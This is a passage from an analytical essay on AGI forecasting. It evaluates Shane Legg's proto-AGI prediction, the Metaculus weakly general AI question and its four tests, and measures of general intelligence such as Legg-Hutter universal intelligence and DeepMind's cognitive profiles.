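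ELLSA gets a "yes" for novel problems under the lenient reading because further training taught it tasks that neither of its original networks could do, such as refusing an impossible instruction. VLAS, which appeared eight months earlier, would probably get the same lenient verdict, and Gemini 2.0 might do better than either. None of the five systems in the table meets all eight strict conditions.

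Gato is the only system in the table that fails the sound condition outright. The first proto-AGI therefore dates to 2025 under Legg's whole list, or to 2022 if sound is treated as a minor detail. The 2025 date is better because Legg gave sound the same weight as vision and movement.

### Could someone have built one by 2019?

The participant who thought Gato seemed to qualify also defended Legg's date, arguing that researchers could have built a qualifying system in 2019 if they had really tried, but that nobody was trying very hard.

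MultiModel is the best evidence for this. It already combined speech, images and text, and sharing one network did little harm. Accuracy at labelling photographs was 66% after joint training and 67% after separate training. Training on photograph labelling alongside grammar, two tasks with no obvious connection, raised the share of sentences that MultiModel analysed without error from 11.7% to 12.7%. Training on all eight tasks raised it to 14.5%. Nothing in these results suggests that adding a simple movement task would have ruined the network.

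The computing power was available too. Gato's main training run took about four days on 256 TPU v3 chips, which Google had introduced in 2018. The idea was not new either, as Reed and colleagues cite a 2018 proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber for "one big net for everything", which would learn to solve more and more kinds of problem.

Other evidence suggests it would have been harder than this. Gato's four days of training don't include the work of training the specialists it copied. Its block-stacking benchmark and most of its text and image data came from projects published in 2021 or 2022, so a team in 2019 would have had to create substitutes.

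Combining more types of data can also make training fail. When Lu and colleagues used a standard design for Unified-IO 2, training on images and text was stable, but adding video made the weight updates grow out of control. With every type of data included, the largest version's error rose sharply after 350,000 steps. Lu and colleagues had to change how the network represented positions and calculated relevance, partly with methods published after 2019. Wang and colleagues also found it easier to connect two experts than to train one undivided network for speech and action.

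These difficulties matter most for large and capable models. Researchers could probably have built a small network in 2019 that labelled a few sounds, followed short commands and moved a simulated arm, so the defence is plausible on the lenient readings. It is weak on the strict ones because Gato, which came more than two years later from one of the best-equipped laboratories in the world, still could not converse reliably or learn new tasks in context.

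Even if the defence is right about the technology, it doesn't make the forecast correct. Legg wrote that he expected "to see" a proto-AGI, so his forecast depended on whether anyone would have the money, motive and patience to build one, as well as on whether it was possible. He was unusually well placed to judge this, since he had helped found one of the few companies that could have tried.

A forecast about what is possible is also much harder to check, as the people who graded Katja Grace's surveys found. Building a proto-AGI with only the chips, data and methods of 2019 might not settle the argument about that year, because the builder would already know which designs had worked since then, which a team in 2019 would have had to find out.

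The defence is more useful for explaining why the forecast missed. It suggests that Legg judged the pace of the technology fairly well but overestimated how soon researchers would want to combine its parts. In the late 2010s, most researchers could make faster progress and publish clearer results by working on one ability at a time.

### How good was the forecast?

The forecast missed its date on every reading. How badly it missed depends on which system counts as the first proto-AGI:

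| First proto-AGI | What the scorer has to accept | Years after the deadline | Wait from the start of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato, May 2022 | Sound doesn't matter | 2.4 | 10.4 years |
| Unified-IO 2, December 2023 | Choosing ready-made moves counts as movement | 4.0 | 12.0 years |
| VLAS, February 2025 | Following commands is enough language | 5.1 | 13.1 years |
| ELLSA, October 2025 | A simulated robot is enough | 5.8 | 13.8 years |

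Proto-AGI took about 30% longer than the eight years Legg allowed if Gato counts, and more than 70% longer if only ELLSA does.

The Brier score ignores this difference. It gives the same penalty to a forecast that came true a month late and one that never came true at all. Legg gave no probability, so here is the penalty for several interpretations of "I expect":

| Meaning of "I expect" | Probability | Score after the miss | Score if it had come true |
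|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly more likely than not | 55% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Likely | 70% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| Very likely | 80% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Almost certain | 95% | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Because the forecast missed, any probability above 50% scores worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. Most people would take an unqualified "I expect" to mean about 70% or 80%, which scores 0.49 to 0.64. A sceptic who had given the event a 10% chance would have scored 0.01.

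To take the length of the delay into account, one can treat the proto-AGI forecast as a full distribution. Suppose that it had the same log-normal shape and spread (σ = 0.372) as Legg's forecast of human-level AGI. The probability he gave to the first eight years then determines how likely he should have thought a wait at least as long as the real one:

| Chance of proto-AGI by the end of 2019 | Chance of waiting at least until Gato | Until Unified-IO 2 | Until ELLSA |
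|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 21% | 11% | 6% |
| 70% | 11% | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 6% | 3% | 1% |

For example, a 70% chance within eight years gives a median wait of 6.6 years. Gato arrived after 10.4 years, which is 1.57 times as long. The natural logarithm of 1.57 is 0.45, or 1.22 times the spread, so under a bell curve the chance of a longer wait is 11%.

If Gato was the first proto-AGI, the delay was ordinary bad luck for an only mildly confident forecaster. If ELLSA was the first, a forecaster who gave proto-AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2019 should have thought such a long wait very unlikely, and was probably too confident about the date.

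## The Metaculus question on weakly general AI

On 18 January 2020, less than three weeks after Legg's deadline, the forecasting website Metaculus opened a question that provides the pass marks, judge and probability missing from his forecast. In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, Anthony (2020) asked for the date on which someone would announce a single system able to pass four specific tests. About 1,800 people have answered. Their combined median has ranged between 2025 and about 2051, and in late October 2026 it was September 2027.

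### How Metaculus turns forecasts into a date

Anyone can sign up and forecast on Metaculus, as its *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. The site is not a prediction market, so forecasters don't trade. They enter a percentage for a yes-or-no question, and for a question about a date they draw a curve that spreads probability over the possible dates. The site merges the curves into a "community prediction" that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and people usually quote its median date.

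Metaculus ranks the active forecasts from oldest to newest and gives the *n*th a weight proportional to e<sup>√n</sup>, so newer forecasts count for more. With only three forecasts, the shares are 22%, 33% and 45%. If those forecasts, from oldest to newest, put the chance of the event before 2030 at 20%, 50% and 80%, the combined chance is 57%, compared with a plain average of 50%. With 1,800 active forecasts, the newest 60 or so carry half the weight, and the newest 200 carry more than nine-tenths. A few dozen people reacting to the same news can therefore move the median by years, even if no one else changes their forecast.

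Metaculus also scores forecasters, using what its *Scores FAQ* calls a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If they were instead awarded the probability they gave to the correct outcome, someone who believed that an event was 80% likely would expect 0.68 points for answering 80% and 0.8 for answering 100%. The incentive to answer honestly is weak for a question that may take many years to resolve, and this one can stay open until 2200.

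### The four tests

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) preserves the original wording. The system has to:

1. pass, reliably, the kind of Turing test that decided the silver award of the Loebner Prize;
2. score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge;
3. reach the 75th percentile of human students on the full mathematics section of an SAT exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages;
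4. learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, in the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

The Loebner Prize was a yearly chatbot contest. Nobody ever won its silver prize, which was for a program that judges could not tell from a person in typed conversation.

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun. In "The piano would not go through the door because it was too wide", "it" means the piano. With "narrow" in place of "wide", "it" means the door. The grammar is the same in both cases, so the reader has to know something about pianos and doors. Winogrande, the version suggested in the question, has about 44,000 such problems. Its creators filtered out many that a program could solve from word associations alone. People score about 94%.

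The SAT is an American university entrance exam, and in 2016 the 75th percentile in mathematics was a score of 600. The AI must read the questions from images of the pages, so the exam also tests vision. The criteria describe all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person, which understates the difficulty of the SAT, since three-quarters of SAT takers score below this mark.

Montezuma's Revenge is a 1984 game about exploring an underground pyramid. To earn the first points, the player has to climb down ladders, jump to a rope, avoid a rolling skull and reach a key. A mistake at almost any stage kills the character. A program that presses buttons at random hardly ever reaches the key, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

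The question also excludes systems "cobbled together" from parts that each specialise in one test. The system must be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or describe its progress while it plays. The rule doesn't require a single set of weights, but a language model that handed the game to a separate Atari program would fail. *None of these indicators actually imply that the "AGI" meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity* argues that a language model such as GPT-5, fine-tuned on the language, mathematics and game tests, would count as unified because the same weights would do everything. That is a fair reading of the rule, though the article acknowledges that fine-tuning for one test could damage performance on the others.

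A public demonstration settles the question, and so does a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system can meet the criteria. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts the author chooses decide by majority vote. The resolution date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judges only accept it later.

### Changes to the wording

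The original SAT test required that a model's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. This made sense in 2020, when researchers assembled their training data deliberately. Developers now train models on much of the web, which must contain far more than ten SAT exams, and they rarely publish what they used. A strict judge would have had to reject nearly every leading model, however good it was at mathematics. Forecasters were still arguing about the limit in 2024, but later versions of the criteria omit it, which makes the test easier to pass and to judge.

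Metaculus clarified the Turing test criterion in a way that made it harder to meet. Its administrators pointed out that judges in past Loebner contests had asked the chatbots Winograd questions. They therefore interpret the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, so a friendly chat with members of the public would not count.

### What Gato did to the median

RTInsights' *Is Gato the Generalist AI We've Been Waiting For (or Fearing)?* reports that after DeepMind published Gato in May 2022, the median fell from June 2033 to January 2027. One forecaster moved to 2026, having been at 2034 "when the community was at 2042". The two accounts seem to disagree by nine years about the earlier median, but the median had already fallen sharply in April:

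- Leong (2022), in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, reported on 12 April that the date for AGI had moved six years earlier, to 2036, and credited recent papers. This was almost certainly the same question, and it puts the previous median at 2042.
- *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), from 19 April, gives 2033.

The forecaster was therefore remembering the median from before April, while RTInsights compared the dates just before and after Gato. An undated update to the 19 April post gives 2029. The median may have dropped further to that year before Gato, or the update may have caught it partway through the drop that followed. Gato can account for at most six and a half of the 15 years between 2042 and 2027.

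The forecaster's reason for changing the forecast is more informative than the size of the change. The forecaster had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine "wordy things" with game playing in one system. If researchers never found the combination exciting, the question could stay open long after the technology was ready. Gato combined the two, so the forecaster dropped this doubt. But Gato showed only that one laboratory had wanted to combine them once, not that anyone would want to put a system through the question's four tests. The question was still open in late October 2026.

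A change of several years in a Metaculus median is also weaker evidence than it looks. In July 2022, the median of a harder companion question was June 2036. By September it was July 2043, a move of seven years in the opposite direction. Forecasters also find such changes hard to predict. Tamay (2020), in *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect…*, asked Metaculus users to predict which date for AGI the site's best forecasters would give two years later. The users' median prediction was May 2035, but the best forecasters gave June 2030.

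### Why the date receded while AI improved

According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, the median rose a little after Gato, to 2028 by the end of October 2022. It fell again after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Leong (2023) noted in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* that by 24 March 2023 the median was a little over two years away.

| When | Median date | Source |
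|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2051 | The Decoder |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| May 2022, after Gato | January 2027 | RTInsights |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
| 24 March 2023 | About mid-2025 | Leong |
| Late 2024 | 11 December 2026 | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | Anthony |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | Metaculus |
| Late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | Metaculus |

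Between late 2024 and June 2026 the median moved a year and a half later, although AI was improving quickly. Most of the delay follows arithmetically from time passing without an announcement. In late 2024 the community put a quarter of its probability before 10 September 2025, half before 11 December 2026 and three-quarters before 5 October 2029. Once the September date had passed without an announcement, forecasters with no other news should have taken the midpoint of the remaining probability as their new median. If the probability between the old median and October 2029 is spread evenly, that midpoint falls in May 2028. A more realistic curve, with more of the probability near the start, puts it at about the end of 2027. The actual median in October 2025 was 17 October 2027, so the passage of time can account for the whole delay up to that point.

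Over the following months, forecasters again became more optimistic about the remaining period, even as their median date moved later. In October 2025, the quartiles shown beside Tamay's question were April 2026 and May 2031. Removing the first quarter of the probability, which covered dates up to April 2026, would have moved the median to the end of 2028 or later, but by June 2026 it had reached only June 2028.

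Opinion about AI also cooled for part of 2025. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, lists the Metaculus community among several forecasters who moved their AGI dates later between 2025 and 2026. It also found that everyone on its list who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, illustrates the change with the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The median date for weakly general AI kept moving later throughout this change in opinion, which suggests that doubts about AI's abilities were not the main reason for the delay.

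The "key factors" that forecasters voted for on the site are of little help. In October 2025 the two most popular were a Chinese war over Taiwan and an AI's admission to an arts university in Vienna.

By late October 2026 the median had moved earlier by almost ten months. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its success at unfamiliar games bears directly on the test that most people regarded as unmet. The lower quartile was 23 September 2026, a month in the past. Some of the probability on past dates probably came from forecasts that nobody had updated. But it could also be a sensible bet that the judges will eventually accept a system announced by then, since the question would resolve to the announcement date.

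### The Turing test

Researchers have come close to running this test. In a 2025 experiment at the University of California, San Diego, 284 people played 1,023 five-minute rounds of Turing's imitation game, in which each interrogator messaged a person and a program at the same time. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, interrogators picked it as the human 73% of the time. A score above 50% means that interrogators chose the program more often than the real person. Without this character, GPT-4.5 scored 36%. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, scored 23%.

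An experiment from the same university a year earlier used a simpler design, in which each interrogator talked to one partner and judged whether it was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%.

These results are well above the 30% that Turing predicted, but the interrogators were students and paid online participants, and they had only five minutes. Informed judges would know better questions to ask, such as how to make a chemical weapon. Most people would be puzzled or make a joke, while a commercial model tends to recite its policy. A developer could train a version without such habits, but the question counts only systems that exist, so a developer would have to choose to train one. The AGI Society's comparison of GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence lists only "prior GPT evidence" for the imitation game. The most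 capable models of 2026 would probably do better than GPT-4.5, but no adversarial test with expert judges has confirmed this yet.

### Language and mathematics

Recent models could almost certainly pass the Winograd test. Networks fine-tuned on Winogrande scored above 90% by about 2021. GPT-4, a general model, scored 87.5% in 2023 after seeing only five examples. Developers have since moved on to harder tests, so few scores are available for recent models.

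Some people date the Winograd success too early. Blockchain News describes a February 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, that counts three of the four tests as passed: the Turing test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. But GPT-3 narrowly missed the required score on the original Winograd problems, where its best result was just under 90%, and fell far short on Winogrande, the harder set that the question recommends, where its best was about 78%.

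GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT math section in 2023, around the 89th percentile. OpenAI supplied most of the exam as text, which left some doubt about whether the model could do as well from printed pages. Leading models now read printed pages routinely, and the mathematics is far below their level. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Now that the limit on training data is gone, a current model would almost certainly pass.

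### Montezuma's Revenge

Specialist programs mastered this game years ago, but they needed a lot of practice. An Atari console draws 60 frames a second, so 100 hours of play is 21.6 million frames. Researchers in the 2010s commonly trained an agent on 200 million frames per game, or about 926 hours.

DeepMind made the first big advance by rewarding an agent for reaching unfamiliar parts of Montezuma's Revenge. Engadget's *Google DeepMind AI learns to play 'Montezuma's Revenge'* (2016) reports that the agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms, while an earlier version without this reward explored two. Two years later, the best method still averaged only 11,347 points and had finished the first level in one of ten tries, according to *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Stanley and Clune, 2018).

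Their own algorithm, Go-Explore, instead kept a record of the places it had reached, returned to a promising one and explored from there. Returning to earlier places avoids a common problem with rewards for novelty, in which an agent stops going back to a place before it has explored everything beyond it. Once Go-Explore had found a good route, a neural network practised the route until it could follow it reliably. *go explore* (2018), a blog post from the day of the announcement, calls the headlines "eye-popping" but notes that the results were controversial. One complaint was that Go-Explore could return to a place by reloading a saved game, which a player with standard controls can't do.

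The result came sooner than Metaculus users had expected. Their final estimate on an earlier question by Anthony (2017), about when AI would master the game, was June 2019, seven months after Go-Explore. But mastering the game within 100 hours is harder. DeepMind's Agent57, which in 2020 became the first program to beat the average person on all 57 standard Atari games, used tens of billions of frames per game. A successor did the same in 2022 with 390 million frames per game, which is still about 1,800 hours of play.

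Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021) limits the AI to half an hour of play, 200 times less than the question on weakly general AI allows. In November 2025 its median was April 2026, a year and a half before the median for weakly general AI. Only 62 people had answered the Montezuma's Revenge question, and a specialist program can satisfy it. Still, they expected the AI to succeed sooner with less practice, so they evidently didn't think the game alone would delay weakly general AI.

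General models have a different problem, which is seeing where they are and acting precisely. They may already know the map of the pyramid from web pages, and the criteria don't forbid this. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* tested Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a computer through its screen, and found that it struggled with spatial relationships. In a 2025 benchmark, leading models played classic games using only raw screen images and no special tools, and none made much progress.

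By late 2026 the evidence was much stronger. GPT-6 Astra worked out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the human baseline on almost every level. Notebookcheck reports that it also finished Portal, a three-dimensional puzzle game, in about 3,300 tool calls for less than $600. The game froze while Astra reasoned, and the whole run took about 24 hours. Such pauses might be acceptable for Montezuma's Revenge, because the limit is "the equivalent of" 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests that the limit applies to in-game time.

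Neither the ARC-AGI-3 result nor the Portal result meets the Montezuma's Revenge requirement. The ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player's next move, whereas the skull in Montezuma's Revenge keeps rolling. Portal can be finished without the exact jumps that Montezuma's Revenge requires. Astra could probably explore all 24 rooms if someone paused the game for it, but no published run shows this.

| Test | Best evidence | What is missing |
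|---|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 judged human in 73% of rounds | Well-informed, adversarial judges |
| Winograd | Over 90% for fine-tuned networks; 87.5% for GPT-4 | A published score for a current general model |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 at about the 89th percentile | A formal test from page images alone |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Specialists mastered it with far more than 100 hours; Astra finished Portal | Any qualifying run by a general model |
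| All four on one system | None known | The whole trial |

Mollick's tally credits three different models, so it would not satisfy the question even if every entry were correct. The obstacle now looks more like a lack of interest than a lack of ability. The Portal run cost less than $600, and any large laboratory could afford a panel of expert judges. But the developers of the strongest models gain little from having them play a 1984 video game or compete at imitating people. The forecaster who stopped worrying about incentives in 2022 had identified the main reason the question remains open.

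### Do these tests measure general AI?

Critics object that forecasters are predicting when a system will pass four odd tests, and that the title misleads people into reading the result as a date for general AI. Because all four tasks are short, a system could pass them and still be unable to do a job that takes weeks. A system that could do such a job might also fail the tests because it refuses to pretend to be human. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues instead that the question "seems resolved in spirit since 2020", when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. Some critics also suspect that many forecasters ignore the criteria and give a date for whatever they mean by AGI, in which case the median mixes answers to different questions.

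The usual defence of the question's criteria is that a forecast needs fixed tests if anyone is to judge it later. Metaculus says that it specifies questions carefully so that everyone understands beforehand which outcomes count. Leong conceded in 2022 that the criteria weren't quite what people mean by AGI, but thought that a forecasting competition needed something objective. This defence holds for the game and the two exams, where a score either reaches the mark or doesn't, but it is weaker for the rest of the question. Metaculus had to interpret the Turing test afterwards, the limit on SAT exams proved impossible to check, and whether a system is "unified" is still a matter of opinion, with a vote by three people as the last resort.

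The critics are right about what the median means, but a vaguer question would have been worse, as the defenders say. If Brockman's statement that AGI had arrived had been enough to resolve the question, it would have closed in September 2026 without anyone learning whether GPT-6 Astra could do any specific task. The median is best read as a forecast of when somebody will announce a system that passes these tests, which includes the time it takes for somebody to try.

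The question also requires different abilities from Legg's list. It doesn't require hearing or control of a body, so a language model that passed all four Metaculus tests might be unable to move a robot arm. But it requires far more than "basic" language and problem-solving. ELLSA, which meets Legg's conditions on the lenient readings, has not shown mathematical ability close to what the SAT requires.

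### The harder companion question

A second Metaculus question drops the qualifier "weakly" and adds a requirement involving a robot. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, its Turing test lasts two hours and allows images and audio as well as text, and judges are instructed to ask difficult questions and identify the machine. The system must also average at least 90% on exam questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and pass a programming test in which only its first answer counts.

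For the robot test, the system must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from written instructions. This is much harder than stacking blocks because the kit has many small parts that must fit together in the right order. One successful demonstration is enough. The criteria require only that "at least some humans" can do each task, whereas all four tasks in the weaker question are meant to be easy for a typical college-educated person.

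The companion question's median was February 2033 in June 2026, and a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog found it unchanged on 4 September. By late October it was 8 November 2030, with quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The gap between the two questions' medians had narrowed from more than four and a half years to a little over three. Excellent language and mathematics abilities do little to close the remaining gap, because a developer also needs a robot that can assemble the car.

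## Other definitions and measures of general AI

Legg's forecast and the Metaculus question are both checklists of abilities, so a system can pass either one and still fail at something equally basic that the checklist omits. Researchers, often including Legg, have tried to avoid this problem by scoring an agent on every possible task or by comparing it with people across the whole range of human thinking. Nobody appears to have published a score on any of these measures for the strongest models of late 2026, but the measures help explain why people disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

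### Universal intelligence

Four years before Legg's forecast, *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) condensed dozens of experts' definitions of intelligence into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition applies to any agent, human or not. An environment is anything, such as a maze or a game of chess, that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and a numerical reward. The total reward from any one environment can't exceed 1.

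The measure takes in an agent, π, and gives a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ ∈ E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K is the environment's complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a long random string needs a program about as long as itself. Each extra binary digit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

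Suppose that only three environments exist, that their programs are unrealistically short, and that we compare two agents. One is a chess program that can do nothing else, and the other is a mediocre learner.

| Environment | K | Weight | Chess program's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same button always pays | 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.8 |
| The paying button alternates | 3 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.6 |
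| Chess | 5 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.1 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.031** | **0.278** |

The learner scores nearly nine times as high, although it plays chess very badly. Legg and Hutter reach the same conclusion about Deep Blue, which gets full credit for one fairly complex environment and almost none for the rest.

Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. After 2, 4, 6, 8, most people expect 10. The formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but it gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that expect 10. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The objection matters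 in practice because everyday tasks, such as making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, have very long descriptions and therefore get almost no weight.

Nobody can compute the measure exactly, because it covers infinitely many environments and because K can't be computed in general. To find K for an environment, one would have to check whether any program shorter than the best one known also describes it. Some of those programs run forever, and no general procedure can identify them all in advance, so a researcher who finds a short program generally can't prove that it is the shortest.

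K also depends on the programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. Switching languages changes K by at most a fixed number of digits, the length of a program that translates between them, but even a few digits can change the weights a great deal. In a language with chess built in, for example, chess might take 2 digits and the two button games 7 and 6. The chess program would then score 0.25 and the learner 0.04, reversing their ranking.

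Legg and Veness's 2011 test generates programs at random. Short programs turn up more often, so the test doesn't need to compute Kolmogorov complexity (K) to give them more weight. The programs are written in a language with eight basic symbols. The software discards any program that takes more than 1,000 steps to respond to an action, which removes those that never stop. It also runs each program twice, the second time with gains and losses swapped, so that random behaviour scores zero on average.

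When agents had 100,000 turns to learn each environment, they finished in the order Legg and Veness expected. MC-AIXI, the game-learning program from Legg's 2009 talk, came first, followed by three standard reinforcement learners, an agent that tracked only the average reward of each action, and an agent that acted at random. With fewer turns, MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learnt slowly. Small changes to the language didn't affect the results much, but Legg and Veness tried only one basic language and called the dependence on this choice perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure.

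Gato would probably score close to zero on this test, because it showed no clear ability to learn new control tasks without fine-tuning. MC-AIXI would probably beat it, even though it couldn't see a screen, because a universal intelligence score depends mostly on how well an agent learns and little on the skills it already has. GPT-6 Astra should do far better than Gato, since it can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by acting and watching the results.

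The Legg-Hutter measure is now used mainly as a theoretical concept. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, defines progress in AI as an increase in an agent's "(hypothetical) Legg-Hutter intelligence score".

### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues compared systems with people instead. Their 2023 framework takes in a system's performance on non-physical tasks and gives a level from 0 to 5, along with a verdict of "narrow" or "general":

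| Level | Standard | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Spelling and grammar checkers |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | The best modern chess programs |

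Level 0 means no AI. To count as general, a system has to reach the standard on most of a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills. Requiring only most tasks makes the framework more forgiving than Legg's list, where one missing ability is enough to fail. Morris and colleagues didn't specify exactly which tasks to include. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), which builds on their table, reports that it was hard to determine which stage the language models of its time had reached.

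In 2023 Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT as Emerging AGI and no system as Competent AGI. Gato would rate as Emerging at best, because it conversed poorly and its work with a robot arm doesn't count towards the rating.

Astra's published results can't be converted directly into a level. The AGI Society lists OpenAI's figures of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These are shares of the available marks, not percentiles among skilled adults. Astra's AutomationBench score would be above the Competent standard if the median skilled adult scored 30%, but well below it if they scored 80%. Astra's results in mathematics and programming make Competent AGI a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require testing skilled people on the same tasks.

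### Ten abilities and one percentage

The 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues produces a percentage, with 100% meaning AGI. They started from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed by finding out which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues gave each of ten such abilities 10 points:

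| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a dropped bottle | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in order | 2 | 4 |
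| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without making up facts when asked about history | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The total for GPT-5 is a point lower than the average Fourati worked with. The score more than doubled between the two models, but neither got any points for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, and recommend publishing all ten scores. A model that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and users would have to repeat the same information in every conversation.

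Gato would score very little, since it could not hear, its conversation was superficial, and the definition gives no credit for controlling a robot.

A copy of the project's website from August 2026 still lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Benjamin Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, expects that GPT-5.4, with software that lets it work as an agent, would score above 57%, with gains especially in memory. How many points it should get depends on what counts as memory. One of the test questions asks what the user discussed with someone the day before. An assistant could answer by searching its saved notes, and a grader who looked only at the answer would mark it correct. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of workaround hides a weakness. Their example of real long-term memory is a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights in response to experience. On their view, a model that had full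 marks for the other nine abilities but relied on saved notes for memory would score only about 90%.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates this approach highly because it draws on a century of test construction and names the group of people it uses for comparison. It adds that, although psychologists developed the theory independently of AI, the weights, the pass mark and how the tests are adapted are discretionary choices that need explaining.

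### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a framework that gives no total at all. Legg is one of the thirteen contributors. They list eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others. An evaluation has three stages:

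1. The system attempts many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in difficulty and format, and have an independent auditor.
2. A large sample of adults attempts the same tasks under the same conditions. The sample should represent the population, except that everyone has at least finished secondary school.
3. For each faculty, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

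If a system beats 870 of 1,000 people at reasoning but only 120 at learning, its profile shows 87% for reasoning and 12% for learning. Burnell and colleagues would treat the low learning score as a serious weakness, however high the other scores were. They say a system above the median on all ten faculties would probably perform well in many real-world settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in the sample, but even then they would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

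If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, so the real share is higher, but still well below half. A system could therefore fail this standard while having a better overall profile than most people.

Burnell and colleagues also disagree with Hendrycks and colleagues about tools. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools and modules, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and users get all of them together. Notes saved by the system could then count towards its memory. Burnell and colleagues accept the drawback that a model's apparent intelligence depends on the software around it, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator.

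The published profiles all describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, launched a public competition to create tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, because good ones were missing. Gato would presumably fall below the median on nearly every faculty. For Astra, the closest evidence is its success on ARC-AGI-3, but those games cover only a small part of what people can learn.

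### Minimal AGI and the search for failures

According to The Decoder, Legg's current standard is "minimal AGI", which is based on what people can typically do. He would test for it in two stages. The system first has to pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people then spend months looking for weak points, with access to every detail of the system. If they find none, the system counts as a minimal AGI.

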